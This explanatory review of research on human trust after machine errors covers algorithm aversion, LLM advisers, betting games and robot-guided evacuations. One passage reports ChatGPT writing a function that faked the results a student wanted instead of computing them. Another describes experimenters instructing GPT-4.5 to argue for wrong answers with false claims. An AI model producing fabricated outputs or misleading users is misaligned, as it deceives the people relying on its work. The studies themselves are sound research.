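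The experiments partly support this account. Offered two models with the same average performance, people preferred the one with the better chance of a near-perfect forecast, even though it was also more likely to miss badly. As the task became more uncertain, they switched to their own predictions, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average. But this account works only if people believe that the human has the better chance of perfection, and the average participant in the 2015 studies believed the opposite. A preference for the option with the best chance of a near-perfect forecast may explain some choices, but it is hard to see how it could explain all of them.

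### The belief that machines do not learn

People may also abandon a machine because they think it will keep making the same mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants in four of their studies to compare the model with the human forecaster on a scale from 1 (model much better) to 5 (human much better). Participants thought the model was better at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently, but that the human was better at learning from mistakes (average ratings of 3.67 to 3.91) and improving with practice (3.63 to 3.85).

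The belief is sensible for a fixed formula, whose weaknesses will persist. But it was a poor reason to choose the human forecaster in the admissions task, because participants received no feedback to learn from during the ten forecasts that counted. There is also no sign that the earlier practice had improved their accuracy, since human forecasts missed by about 27 percentiles in both rounds.

These ratings are only suggestive, because the experimenters did not try to change people's beliefs about learning and test whether their choices changed too. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, cite an experiment that comes closer to such a test, in which people relied more on an algorithm's advice after watching it learn and improve. According to Chicago Booth, Dietvorst has similarly suggested that people may think a machine-learning system that improves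 is more likely to become nearly perfect than one that never changes, even if their past records are identical.

### People who preferred the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that Dietvorst's 2015 paper is about what happens after people see an algorithm err. Writers often cite it as proof that people dislike algorithms in general. In the 2019 experiments, participants who had no information about anyone's accuracy preferred advice from algorithms.

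In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice of 163 pounds, and could then revise their guess. The true weight was 164 pounds. Some participants read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. On average, participants moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when it was attributed to the algorithm, and 30% when it was attributed to people. The difference was similar for forecasts of songs' chart positions (37% against 21%) and of how attractive one person would find another (38% against 26%).

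Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers, recruited mainly through a mailing list on judgement and decision making, to predict the results of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to give human advice 14 points more weight than advice from an algorithm, but people gave it about 11 points less.

Logg and colleagues also used the airline task. Before seeing anyone's forecasts, 88% of people chose the algorithm over another participant, and 66% chose it over themselves. The 66% is close to the 65% in the control group of Dietvorst's admissions study, so the two papers' results are largely consistent for people who have not yet seen the algorithm fail. The gap between 88% and 66% also suggests that some apparent aversion to algorithms is attachment to one's own judgement.

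The usual test may exaggerate people's attachment to their own forecasts, because it makes participants give up their forecast in order to use the algorithm's. For that reason, Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz replaced it in *Not So Averse After All* with weight of advice, a measure that lets people move part of the way toward the algorithm's forecast. They can then use the advice and still feel that the answer is theirs.

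Experience in a field can make people less willing to take any advice. Logg and colleagues tested 70 US national security professionals, who made forecasts at work more often than the lay participants did. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either algorithms or people, so algorithm aversion alone does not explain their response. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of the lay participants, who had listened to it.

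Seeing an algorithm err does not always put people off it. Logg and colleagues describe work by Dijkstra in which people still preferred advice from a computer system after seeing it make mistakes. According to Leffrang and colleagues, nearly 80% of participants in Dijkstra's 1999 study wrongly agreed with a flawed system for criminal law. Such misuse is arguably the more dangerous mistake for someone whose job is to check a machine.

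### One bad flood forecast

Leffrang and colleagues came closer than Dietvorst to testing a single failure. Their participants had to forecast a river's water level to decide how high to stack sandbags to protect a city. In each of ten rounds, they made a forecast, saw advice and could revise their forecast before learning the true level. The advice was badly wrong in the first round, when participants who followed it lost 30% of their starting tokens, and good in the other nine. Of the 87 people in the final sample, 42 believed the advice came from an algorithm and 45 believed it came from a human expert.

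The bad forecast did not seem to hurt reliance on the algorithm more than reliance on the expert, although the researchers had expected it to. Between the first and second rounds, the weight of advice changed by almost the same amount in the two groups. By the tenth round, people had increased their use of the algorithm's advice by 0.28 more than their use of the expert's, or by 0.32 after adjusting for their prior expectations. These differences are large relative to the average weight of advice, which was only about 0.36.

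This conflicts only weakly with Prahl and Van Swol's finding. A 95% interval calculated from Leffrang's figures runs from the algorithm losing about 0.26 more weight than the expert after the bad forecast to the expert losing about 0.28 more, and either would be a large effect. The later advantage for the algorithm is better supported, though the first of the two estimates only just meets a lenient threshold for statistical significance.

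The design may also have made people react less strongly to the bad forecast. The screen showed the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods, so people had some evidence that the bad forecast was an exception. Participants had rated the algorithm and the expert about equally before they started. If people punish a machine's errors more than a human's because they expected too much of the machine, there was little reason for them to do so here.

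The growing use of the algorithm fits both the recovery of trust in the dairy and driving experiments and the idea that people need practice to judge their own ability. *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience* treats algorithm aversion and overconfidence as closely related, and cites earlier work in which financial incentives and repeated feedback helped people assess themselves better. People in Dietvorst's studies had feedback on only 10 or 15 forecasts. But those who saw both their own results and the model's favored the model no more than those who saw only the model's, so brief feedback on one's own errors is evidently not enough.

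### Letting people adjust the model slightly

*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024), a review of the possible causes, includes people's wish for agency and control. This suggests a simple remedy, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). They left the model unchanged but let people adjust its forecasts slightly.

In the first experiment, 288 people predicted high school students' percentiles on a maths test. The experimenters told them beforehand that a statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model's forecasts over their own when they had to accept them unchanged, but 76% did when they could adjust each one by up to ten percentiles.

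People chose the model more often when they could adjust its forecasts, but the size of the allowed adjustment hardly mattered. In a later experiment with 816 online workers, 47% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. When they could change them by up to ten or five percentiles, 71% chose it, and 68% did when the limit was two. Two percentiles is small compared with the model's error of 17.5, and people with that limit moved the forecasts by 1.3 percentiles on average.

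Giving people more freedom to adjust a model's forecasts can undo the benefit of using it. In an airline version of the experiment, some people could change 10 of the model's 20 forecasts by as much as they liked. Their use of the model rose from 47% to 77%, but their forecasts were no more accurate than those of people who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all. Some of them changed the forecasts so much that they lost the benefit of choosing the model.

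Participants in these experiments knew that the model was imperfect but had not yet seen it fail. The fourth experiment, with 818 people, examined what happens after they do. Half had to use the model's forecasts for ten students, and the other half could adjust them, either by up to ten percentiles or freely. Everyone then learned how far off their forecasts were. Satisfaction and confidence fell significantly only among those who could not adjust the model's forecasts, although their forecasts were, if anything, slightly more accurate.

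People then chose a method for ten more students. In every group the most popular choice was to use the model with adjustments. But 30% of those who had been able to adjust it earlier now chose to rely on it completely, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to. The average errors in this second round show what was at stake:

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error in percentiles |
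|---|---|
| Model, adjusted by up to ten percentiles | 17.9 |
| Model alone | 18.2 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts without the model | 24.5 |

Forecasters picked their own method, so the more careful ones may have picked the better methods. The ranking still makes sense, because the methods that kept forecasters closest to the model had the smallest errors.

It is less clear that adjusting the model made people more forgiving of it. They received feedback on the adjusted forecasts, which were partly their own work, and the 2015 studies suggest that people are lenient about their own errors. Some of the tolerance in the fourth experiment may therefore have been for their own errors rather than the model's. However, those who had been able to adjust the model were afterwards more confident in it than in their own forecasts, while those who had been forced to use it were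 less confident in it than in their own.

A tight limit on adjustments suits people who have no information beyond what the model uses, as was the case in all these experiments. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research by Fildes and colleagues on supply chain companies, where experts often had information the algorithm lacked. The experts' large corrections to the algorithm's forecasts reduced error, and their small ones were unnecessary. A rule that allowed only small adjustments would have blocked the corrections that helped.

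## Language model advisers that gave wrong answers

Participants in the forecasting experiments knew that the statistical model had erred because the experimenters showed them the right answers. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice usually doesn't see the right answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments to test what difference this makes. People learned to resist a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that was always wrong, but only when the experimenters told them the correct answers. Without those answers, the model persuaded them about as often as one that had always been right.

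### Five conversations with an adviser

Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. Each question had two possible answers, and students got about half of the questions right. One question was whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be at the same size. Participants then discussed five of the questions by text message with "an advisor" and answered them again.

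In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. They warned participants that the adviser might not always be correct.

The first four conversations established the adviser's track record. A helpful adviser argued for the right answer all four times, an unhelpful one for the wrong answer all four times, and a mixed one for each twice. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched.

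The 123 students in the first experiment learned the correct answer after every conversation. On their fifth question, which they had been unsure about, the helpful adviser persuaded 95% of them, the mixed adviser 80% and the unhelpful one 61%. In the second experiment, 128 students had the same kind of conversations without learning the answers, and the helpful, mixed and unhelpful advisers persuaded 90%, 88% and 89% of them.

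The adviser had a harder task in the third experiment, which involved 420 students. This time, the participant had answered the fifth question correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers also randomly assigned who received feedback. The table shows how often participants gave up the right answer after a conversation with the adviser.

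| Adviser's record | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right four times | 67% | 38% |
| Wrong four times | 21% | 48% |

The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance, so a bad record made no detectable difference and probably did not make the adviser more persuasive. Some participants saw only a one-line hint that gave the adviser's answer without an argument. Far fewer of them switched, but the pattern was similar. With feedback, 25% followed a hint from a source that had always been right and 6% followed one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%.

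The helpful adviser was also wrong on the last question, so the 67% does not show good calibration. Two thirds of the people who knew its record had been perfect until then followed its advice and gave up a correct answer they had been almost sure of. Feedback protected people from a bad adviser but made them more likely to accept a good adviser's first error.

### Reliance that began high

Most people followed the adviser from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to distrust it at first and trust it more as it proved reliable. The next table covers participants who received feedback and counts only conversations in which the adviser disagreed with them.

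| Experiment and adviser | First conversation | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, helpful | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| First, mixed | 77% | 54% | 80% |
| First, unhelpful | 56% | 35% | 61% |
| Third, helpful | 74% | 90% | 67% |
| Third, unhelpful | 61% | 42% | 21% |

The fifth column does not continue the other two, because people were unsure about the last question in the first experiment and very sure about it in the third. Reliance on the unhelpful adviser fell by about 20 points over the first four conversations in both of these experiments, although the trends in the third were not statistically reliable. Reliance did not change systematically in the second experiment, where nobody received feedback.

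The 61% in the first experiment is the hardest figure to defend, because these students had just learned that the adviser was wrong four times out of four. The rule of thumb from the first section, which starts from no knowledge and counts successes and failures, gives such an adviser a one in six chance of being right next time. Since there were only two possible answers, the sensible response was to keep the one the adviser argued against.

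Low self-confidence probably explains much of this. The students' average confidence in their original answer was 21%, and the dairy plant operators also kept using a controller they distrusted if they trusted themselves even less. Ratings fell further than use, as they often do with automation. The students rated the unhelpful adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still mostly followed its advice. They had no money at stake, so people with more to lose might have been more careful.

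### Human advisers in the same role

In the fourth experiment, some participants acted as advisers. The researchers recruited 386 American adults online and paired some with each other and the rest with GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model. Everyone who received advice also received feedback, and nobody knew in advance whether the adviser was a person.

People ended up agreeing with the model 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. These figures include conversations in which the adviser had agreed with the person from the start. In the last conversation, the adviser disagreed with everyone, and the model persuaded about 71% of people and the human advisers about 48%, based on each group's results.

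This is weak evidence that people trust machines more than humans. The model was ahead in the first conversation (83% against 50%), before it had any track record, and it argued better. Its messages were about four times as long, and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for the humans. The human advisers had to defend whichever answer the researchers assigned them, often without understanding why it was right. Even when assigned the correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, including the claim that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall.

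Whether people thought the adviser was a human or an AI seems to have made little difference. About half the people who talked to a human thought they were talking to an AI, and they were no more or less likely to change their answer.

Errors reduced the model's influence more than the human advisers'. The model persuaded 90% of people after four correct answers and 55% after two right and two wrong, while the human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%. After two errors, the model still persuaded people about as often as a human who had made none. Its larger drop resembles the special penalty for machines described in research on algorithm aversion, but the model also started from a much higher rate.

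The same figures give a rough estimate of how much more an error counted than a success. In first conversations where the model was as likely to argue for a wrong answer as a right one, it persuaded 74% of people. Four successes therefore raised that rate by 16 points, or 4 each, while two successes and two errors lowered it by 19. If the effects simply add up, each error lowered the rate by about 13.5 points, more than three times as much as a success raised it. This ratio could be well off because the groups were small and a percentage cannot rise past 100, but the automation studies also found that errors count for more than successes.

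### Errors that nobody reports

Many participants without feedback resisted the model's false arguments. In the early conversations of the third experiment, which covered questions participants had felt confident about, the model persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and only 48% when it was wrong. Participants who had received wrong answers without feedback still trusted the adviser on the last question just as much as people whose adviser had always been right.

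Jones and colleagues suggest that these participants were sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. In the second experiment, students without feedback thought the unhelpful adviser had been wrong more often than the helpful one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but their behaviour did not reflect this suspicion.

So a failure lowers trust only if the person learns of it, and a vague sense that something was wrong may not be enough. Similarly, most people missed the robot arm's wrong cues, and trust in the robot did not fall.

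The condition also makes it hard to judge a machine from experience. Suppose an adviser is right with probability p, and its user discovers a share d of its errors and counts everything else as a success. Its apparent reliability is then

1 − d(1 − p)

If an adviser is right 80% of the time and its user catches a quarter of its mistakes, it appears to be right 95% of the time. The user would trust it as much as an adviser that really was right 95% of the time and whose mistakes were all caught. Someone will probably notice when an AI agent deletes the wrong files, but bad career or dietary advice may never be traceable to the chatbot that gave it.

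Even people who knew that the adviser was wrong could not tell why. In the first experiment, the researchers had instructed the unhelpful adviser to mislead students, but the students rated mistakes and an instruction to mislead as about equally likely explanations for its false statements (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7). If users cannot tell a competence violation from an integrity violation, they may respond to a system that is working against them as if it were only making mistakes.

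These findings all come from single sessions with a model that was trying to win an argument. Such a model may be more persuasive than one that errs by accident. The researchers tested the no-feedback condition only on undergraduates.

### Confidently wrong answers in a betting game

In the earlier experiments that Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues describe in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, participants saw 60 questions in a row, each with an answer and a confidence figure from a simulated AI system. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and immediately learned whether they were correct. The questions had fictional premises, so participants could not look up the answers.

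Normally the system was right 70% of the time, and its confidence was a good guide to whether it was right, ranging from 45% to 85% for right answers and from 20% to 55% for wrong ones. One group saw only these normal answers. Another saw ten normal answers, then five wrong answers given with 70–100% confidence, then 45 more normal ones. The researchers later varied the number of confidently wrong answers.

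| Confidently wrong answers | Estimated change in bets (cents) | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Later winnings (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.6 | 6.8 | 207 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 188 |
| 3 | −0.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 193 |
| 5 | −1.4 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 158 |
| 7 | −1.2 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 147 |
| 9 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 118 |

One confidently wrong answer reduced bets by only half a cent, which could be due to chance. Five such answers reduced bets by about a fifth, and further errors did not lower them more.

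After five errors, people's bets never recovered, although the system behaved normally for the remaining 45 questions. They did get better at telling when it was right, from 86% correct judgements up to question 40 to 90% after it, close to the 92% achieved by people who had seen no misleading answers. They had relearned how to read the confidence figure but still bet less on it. In the main experiment, this caution cut their winnings from 5.2 to 4.0 cents per question.

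The paper calls the effect long-term, but the whole experiment took an average of 6.7 minutes, so the 45 normal questions took only about five. Drivers whose simulated car swerved needed longer than that to regain their trust. The participants' caution may also have been reasonable, since a third of the first 15 answers had been badly misleading and they had no indication that this would not happen again.

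Misleading answers lowered bets more when the system gave them with high confidence. Another group saw five correct answers that the system gave with only 10–40% confidence. These were just as misleading and the stakes were the same, but they lowered bets much less.

Jones and colleagues used an adviser that could argue for its wrong answers in ordinary language, as real chatbots do. They also removed the feedback that let people learn in the betting game. The slow recovery of trust in that game applies to people who find out about every error within seconds. In the later experiments, where people got no feedback, they did not lose trust in the first place.

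### Serious errors, late errors and easy ones

How much a visible error damages trust depends partly on what the error could have led to. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people 14 images labeled by an AI system. Some participants played military operators looking for security risks, and others played social media moderators protecting children. Most saw a single false alarm, in which the system flagged something harmless. The error was either serious or minor, and came first, last or at a random point. At the end, participants rated their trust from 1 to 5.

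Trust averaged 2.72 when the system made a serious error on the last image and 3.35 when it made a minor one. One participant said the system "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

In the military setting, people who saw a serious error on the last image rated their trust 0.85 points lower than people who saw no error. In the social media setting, the difference was 0.55 points, which was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Freel and colleagues conclude that high stakes make people less forgiving. That may well be true, but the difference between 0.85 and 0.55 is weak evidence for it, because each of the 16 groups had only about 23 people and the setting had no significant effect overall.

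The evidence on timing is limited because participants rated their trust only once, a problem Ebinger and colleagues also identified in driving studies. Participants who saw an error on the last image had no chance to regain trust before the rating, while those who saw it on the first image then saw 13 correct labels. One person in the second group described going from "bad AI tool" to "surprisingly really good AI tool".

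Errors on easy tasks may also do extra damage to trust. In experiments from 2006, people searched for targets with the help of an automated aid. Those whose aid failed on easy trials came to distrust it on difficult trials as well, and did worse overall than people whose aid failed only on difficult ones. Distrusting a human helper in this way makes sense, since someone who cannot do the easy part is unlikely to manage the hard part. The same inference can be badly wrong for AI, which may write working software and then miscount the letters in a word.

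*Human Learning about AI* (2024) reports that people expect language models to struggle with the same problems humans do. In its laboratory experiments, ChatGPT's success on maths problems was unrelated to how hard humans found them, yet participants used human difficulty to predict it, even after seeing many examples of its performance. Raphaël Raux, who co-wrote the paper, explains in MIT IDE's *New Research Highlights the Psychology and Policy of AI and Algorithms* that people overreact when AI solves hard problems as well as when it fails easy ones. People can therefore trust a chatbot too much on simple problems after it solves a difficult one.

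A newer experiment found little sign that people would pay less to use an AI tool after seeing it fail at easy tasks than after seeing it fail at hard ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, which were either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it produced the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 after errors on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

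Easy errors did slightly lower people's expectations of AI in a questionnaire, so they may have changed opinions more than bids. The conflict with the older result could also be due to how visible the errors were. People can catch an error on an easy task without help but may miss one on a hard task. Anthis and colleagues removed that difference by showing participants every failure and then the total number of failures.

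Participants in this experiment also reacted surprisingly little to the number of errors. If they had expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen, it would have been worth 45 cents to them after one error in ten and 25 cents after five in ten. Their bids differed by only 6 cents between the two cases, rather than 20. But they had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so some of the low bids after a single error may reflect doubt about their own ability to describe a diagram.

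### Distrust that stays with a task

A user who catches a chatbot inventing references could stop trusting it for everything or only for references. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested this by mixing trivia and maths questions and making the system confidently wrong on only one kind. Participants' bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected kind and by more than half as much, 0.53 cents, on the other, even though each question was labelled by kind. In Lee and See's terms, participants' trust had limited functional specificity.

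People who use language models for months seem to distinguish more sharply between the tasks they will and won't use them for. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, interviewed 36 graduate students at a US university, 35 of whom used language models. Nearly all had come across invented output, and 31 checked answers against other sources. Twenty-two had stopped using the models for particular tasks but still used them for others.

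Many people described a specific failure. One student stopped using language models to find research papers because the models kept inventing papers, and weeding out the fakes took as long as a normal search. Another recalled a model's advice to sterilise frogs with ethanol, which would have killed them.

A doctoral student who relied on ChatGPT for statistics noticed that a graph stayed the same whatever data went in. ChatGPT had written a function that generated the results the student wanted to see, and the student had accepted the code without spotting this. After this and another failure, the student went back to documentation and programming forums, and now uses ChatGPT only when those don't help.

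The interviewers asked for stories about trust gained or lost, which probably made single incidents stand out more. The students also work in fields where they can often check an answer, so they had more feedback than someone asking about an unfamiliar subject.

Their continued use of the tools is not good evidence that they had forgiven them. Twenty-five of the 36 reported that their trust had eroded, and many said they kept using the tools because of workload or competition. One explained that in a competitive market, "if you're not doing it, somebody else is."

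## An emergency robot that people followed after it had failed

When a fire alarm went off, volunteers at Georgia Tech followed a robot that had lost its way while guiding them a few minutes earlier. Graduate students who caught a chatbot inventing references, by contrast, often stopped using it to find papers. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had not expected the volunteers to follow the robot. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, which reports their result, is the strongest evidence against the claim that trust collapses after one visible failure.

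### Smoke in the corridor

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how researchers recruited 42 people, mostly college students, without telling them the study's real purpose. A hidden researcher steered a robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side as it led each person to a conference room. Sometimes the robot went into the wrong room first and circled twice.

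The participant then closed the door, filled in a survey and read a magazine article. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the corridor outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participant opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit up in red, with its arms pointing to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway the participant had come in through.

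All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had watched it get lost. The other 16 took part in follow-up tests of worse failures. For several people, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down. In another test, during the emergency, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit. Most people still didn't leave the way they had come in, and some followed its directions towards the room even though furniture blocked it.

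Wagner, Robinette and Howard later reported in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (2018) that 27 of the 29 people who had seen the robot fail "followed or stood by" it. Subtracting the main experiment leaves 14 of the 16 people in the follow-up tests. This figure somewhat overstates how many obeyed, because it includes people who stood beside the robot as it pointed at a dark room but did not walk in.

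Only 13 people saw the robot get lost, so even though all of them followed it, the true share who would follow could be as low as 75%. A more serious problem is that everyone followed the reliable robot too. The detour may have greatly reduced people's trust in the robot that got lost but left them with enough to follow it, and the experiment could not have detected that loss.

Following the robot was also more reasonable than the word "overtrust" suggests. The smoke was in the corridor people had come through, and in the main experiment the robot pointed to a real exit. No group faced the smoke without a robot, so it's unclear how many people would have gone to the back of the building anyway. The dark room test is better evidence of misuse, but it included very few people.

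### The same failure on a screen

The result surprised the researchers because virtual robots that failed in similar ways had lost many of their followers. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2017), Robinette, Howard and Wagner had people recruited online find their way through two virtual mazes, choosing before each one whether to use a guide robot. Bad robots either wandered for about 90 seconds before finding the exit or stopped in a corner far from it. Which of these failures people saw made no reliable difference.

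In one experiment, 106 people played for a $1 bonus that shrank with time. In another, 129 people had to leave a building quickly enough to "survive". Among those who used a bad robot in the first maze, the share who said they trusted it fell by 53 percentage points in both experiments. The share who used it fell by 50 points in the survival experiment but only 30 in the bonus experiment. Even use of a good robot fell by 17 points in the bonus experiment, partly because some people wanted to try the maze by themselves.

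In the bonus experiment, 42 of 60 people chose the bad robot again, and 20 of those 42 did not say they trusted it. Curiosity was the most common reason in their comments. Others thought a bad guide was better than none, although the experimenters had told them that people typically earned nothing with a bad guide and about 50 cents without one.

An experiment in a virtual office is a closer comparison with the real building. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015), Robinette, Howard and Wagner had a robot lead people to a meeting room, either directly or by a detour through another room. A fire alarm then sounded, and people had 30 seconds to get out. They could follow the robot to one exit or a clearly visible sign to another about as far away. Of the 56 people whose robot had gone straight to the meeting room, 71% followed it, compared with 24% of the 58 whose robot had taken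 the detour. If the true rate in the real building had also been 24%, the chance of all 13 people there following the robot would have been about one in 100 million.

*Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2020) tested 480 people in a similar office, but neither exit was visible from where they started. For half of them, a crowd ran in the opposite direction to the robot's exit. The table includes only the robots that led people all the way, because few people followed a robot that stood still and pointed to the next robot.

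| Situation | Followed or reused a robot that had done well | Followed or reused a robot that had done badly |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual maze, bonus at stake | 83% | 70% |
| Virtual maze, survival at stake | 97% | about 50% |
| Virtual office, exit sign in view | 71% | 24% |
| Virtual office, no exit in view | 75% | 60% |
| Virtual office, crowd running the other way | 45% | 12% |
| Real building with smoke, main experiment | 100% | 100% |

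### Why they followed

Time pressure alone cannot explain the difference, because most people in the virtual office abandoned the bad robot despite a countdown on the screen. In the mazes, a threat to survival made people warier from the start, with 70% choosing the robot for the first maze, compared with 85% when only a bonus was at stake.

Real smoke might affect people differently. Wagner and colleagues suggest that stress narrows attention to the most obvious route, which here was the one the robot pointed to. But panic is a poor explanation for the participants' behaviour, because some said they never felt in immediate danger, and people followed the robot whether or not they found the emergency realistic.

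The robot's physical presence probably mattered. Wagner and colleagues cite an experiment by Bainbridge and others in which people threw books in the trash when a robot in the room told them to, but not when it gave the instruction by video from another room. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues later set off a smoke alarm without warning in a real building, and 95% of participants followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit (*Characterizing Evacuee Behavior During a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, 2023). That study replicates the high rate of following, but it mainly compared individuals with groups and one way of guiding them with another, so it provides little evidence about whether people forgive a robot's failure.

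However, people don't always follow a physically present robot. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner (2021) describes an evacuation experiment by another group in which only about 12% of people followed the robot. He also says that physical experiments meant to check findings from his laboratory's virtual experiments have had mixed results.

The explanation I find most convincing is that people in the real building saw no alternative to following the robot. In the virtual offices, the robot lost 47 points after a detour when an exit sign was in view and 33 when a crowd showed another way out. With neither, it lost 15 points, which could be due to chance. The studies differed in other ways, so this comparison is rough. But it fits the reports of participants in the real building, many of whom said they had not noticed the exit sign and had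 looked almost entirely at the robot.

Lee and Moray's rule is that operators take over when their self-confidence exceeds their trust. It also predicts that people would follow the failed robot, since someone who sees no other way out has little confidence in finding one alone, so even low trust in the robot can exceed it. Wagner and colleagues question whether trust was involved at all, because they think trust requires a person to recognise that they have a choice.

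Some participants may have been trusting the experimenters. Several dismissed the risk as part of the experiment. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* (2016), the researchers also considered that people might have followed out of politeness or because they thought they had to do so to finish the study. An experimenter's announcement that the robot had broken down should have weakened that trust, but participants then found the robot lit up and directing them to an exit, so they could reasonably have assumed that someone had fixed it.

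*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) describes a virtual-reality test designed to rule out some of these explanations. Participants first explore a building freely and learn that they may use any exit. In a second building, the robot makes two obvious navigation errors before a gunman attacks. The robot then gives bad advice, eventually leading people towards the gunman and away from nearby exits. For a comparison group, the robot switches itself off when the attack begins, to show what people do without its advice. The paper gives no figures for how many people followed the robot.

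Participants may also have thought that a robot could get lost on the way to a meeting and still be able to find a fire exit. Most had noticed the earlier mistake, but the robot's label suggested that emergencies were its real job. The Monitor quotes the researchers as saying that only errors during the emergency itself persuaded anyone not to follow the robot. If so, a failure may change what people do only when it occurs in the task at hand.

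Participants' answers about trust don't establish whether they still trusted the robot after the detour. When the researchers asked whether they had trusted it, 81% indicated that following the robot meant they had. Wagner and colleagues think these people inferred their trust from what they had done. In the virtual mazes, by contrast, many people used a robot again while saying they did not trust it. A trust rating taken just before the alarm would be better evidence.

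### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine indicates without looking for other evidence or giving it proper weight. The participants who watched the robot and missed the exit sign fit this description. So does the trained crew of the Royal Majesty, who relied on a faulty navigation system until their ship ran aground. Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics quoted in the Monitor, considers automation bias one of the biggest problems with military personnel, "or anyone".

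People can also notice a danger and comply anyway. Wagner and colleagues describe a study in which a robot waited outside a locked student dormitory and asked passers-by to let it in. Of the 15 people who recognised that it might be carrying a bomb, 13 let it in. A visible failure can make people more suspicious of a machine, but suspicion hardly changed what these people did.

So a person who keeps relying on the machine may not have noticed the evidence against it, as with the exit sign, or may have noticed it and gone along anyway. Pointing out the machine's errors could help in the first case but would probably do less in the second.

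### An apology at the moment of choice

In the virtual office, a short message could restore much of people's willingness to follow the robot after a detour if it came during the emergency. The robot displayed an apology or a promise to be a better guide, either on arrival at the meeting room or during the emergency, when people were choosing a way out. Neither message raised the share of people who followed the robot significantly above 24% when shown on arrival. During the emergency, both raised it to about the level of the robot that had made no mistake. An empty speech bubble at the same moment had no significant effect, so the messages did more than draw attention to the robot.

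Robinette and colleagues suggest that a promise to do better "next time" does little to persuade people because there may be no next time, whereas a promise about "this time" concerns a decision the person is already making. The evidence that timing matters is stronger for promises than for apologies, since the difference between early and late apologies could have been due to chance.

Nayyar and Wagner (2018), in *When Should a Robot Apologize?*, repeated the test and varied the conditions:

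| Condition | Followed after an early message | Followed after a late message |
|---|---|---|
| Standard emergency | 23% | 70% |
| Shorter survey before the emergency | 33% | 58% |
| Late message shown for 5 seconds | – | 68% |
| Late message shown for 3 seconds | – | 53% |
| No emergency | 42% | 50% |

The researchers shortened the survey to test whether early messages fail because people forget them. With the shorter survey, people followed the robot more often after early messages and less often after late ones. Fading memories of both the message and the mistake would explain this pattern, but either change could be due to chance. When there was no emergency, the timing of the message made no reliable difference.

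Both studies probably exaggerate the benefit of a late message because they excluded people who could not identify the message afterwards. The replication excluded 234 of 558 participants for this reason. In the standard version, the late message stayed visible for as long as the robot was in view, so people who immediately went another way had less time to read it and were more likely to miss it and be excluded.

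About 60 people started in each group, and 23 of the 33 who remained in the standard late group after exclusions followed the robot. In the worst case, where nobody excluded from that group followed it, the figure would be about 38% instead of 70%. In the group given a five-second message, 68% followed the robot, which suggests that longer exposure does not explain the whole effect, but even that group included only people who remembered the message.

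The 2015 study also tested the message "This exit is closer", which the robot displayed during the emergency without an apology or a promise. Significantly more people followed the robot when it showed this message than when it showed none. The robot's exit was about as far away as the marked one, but participants did not check.

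## Robots and advisers that apologise, explain, deny or promise

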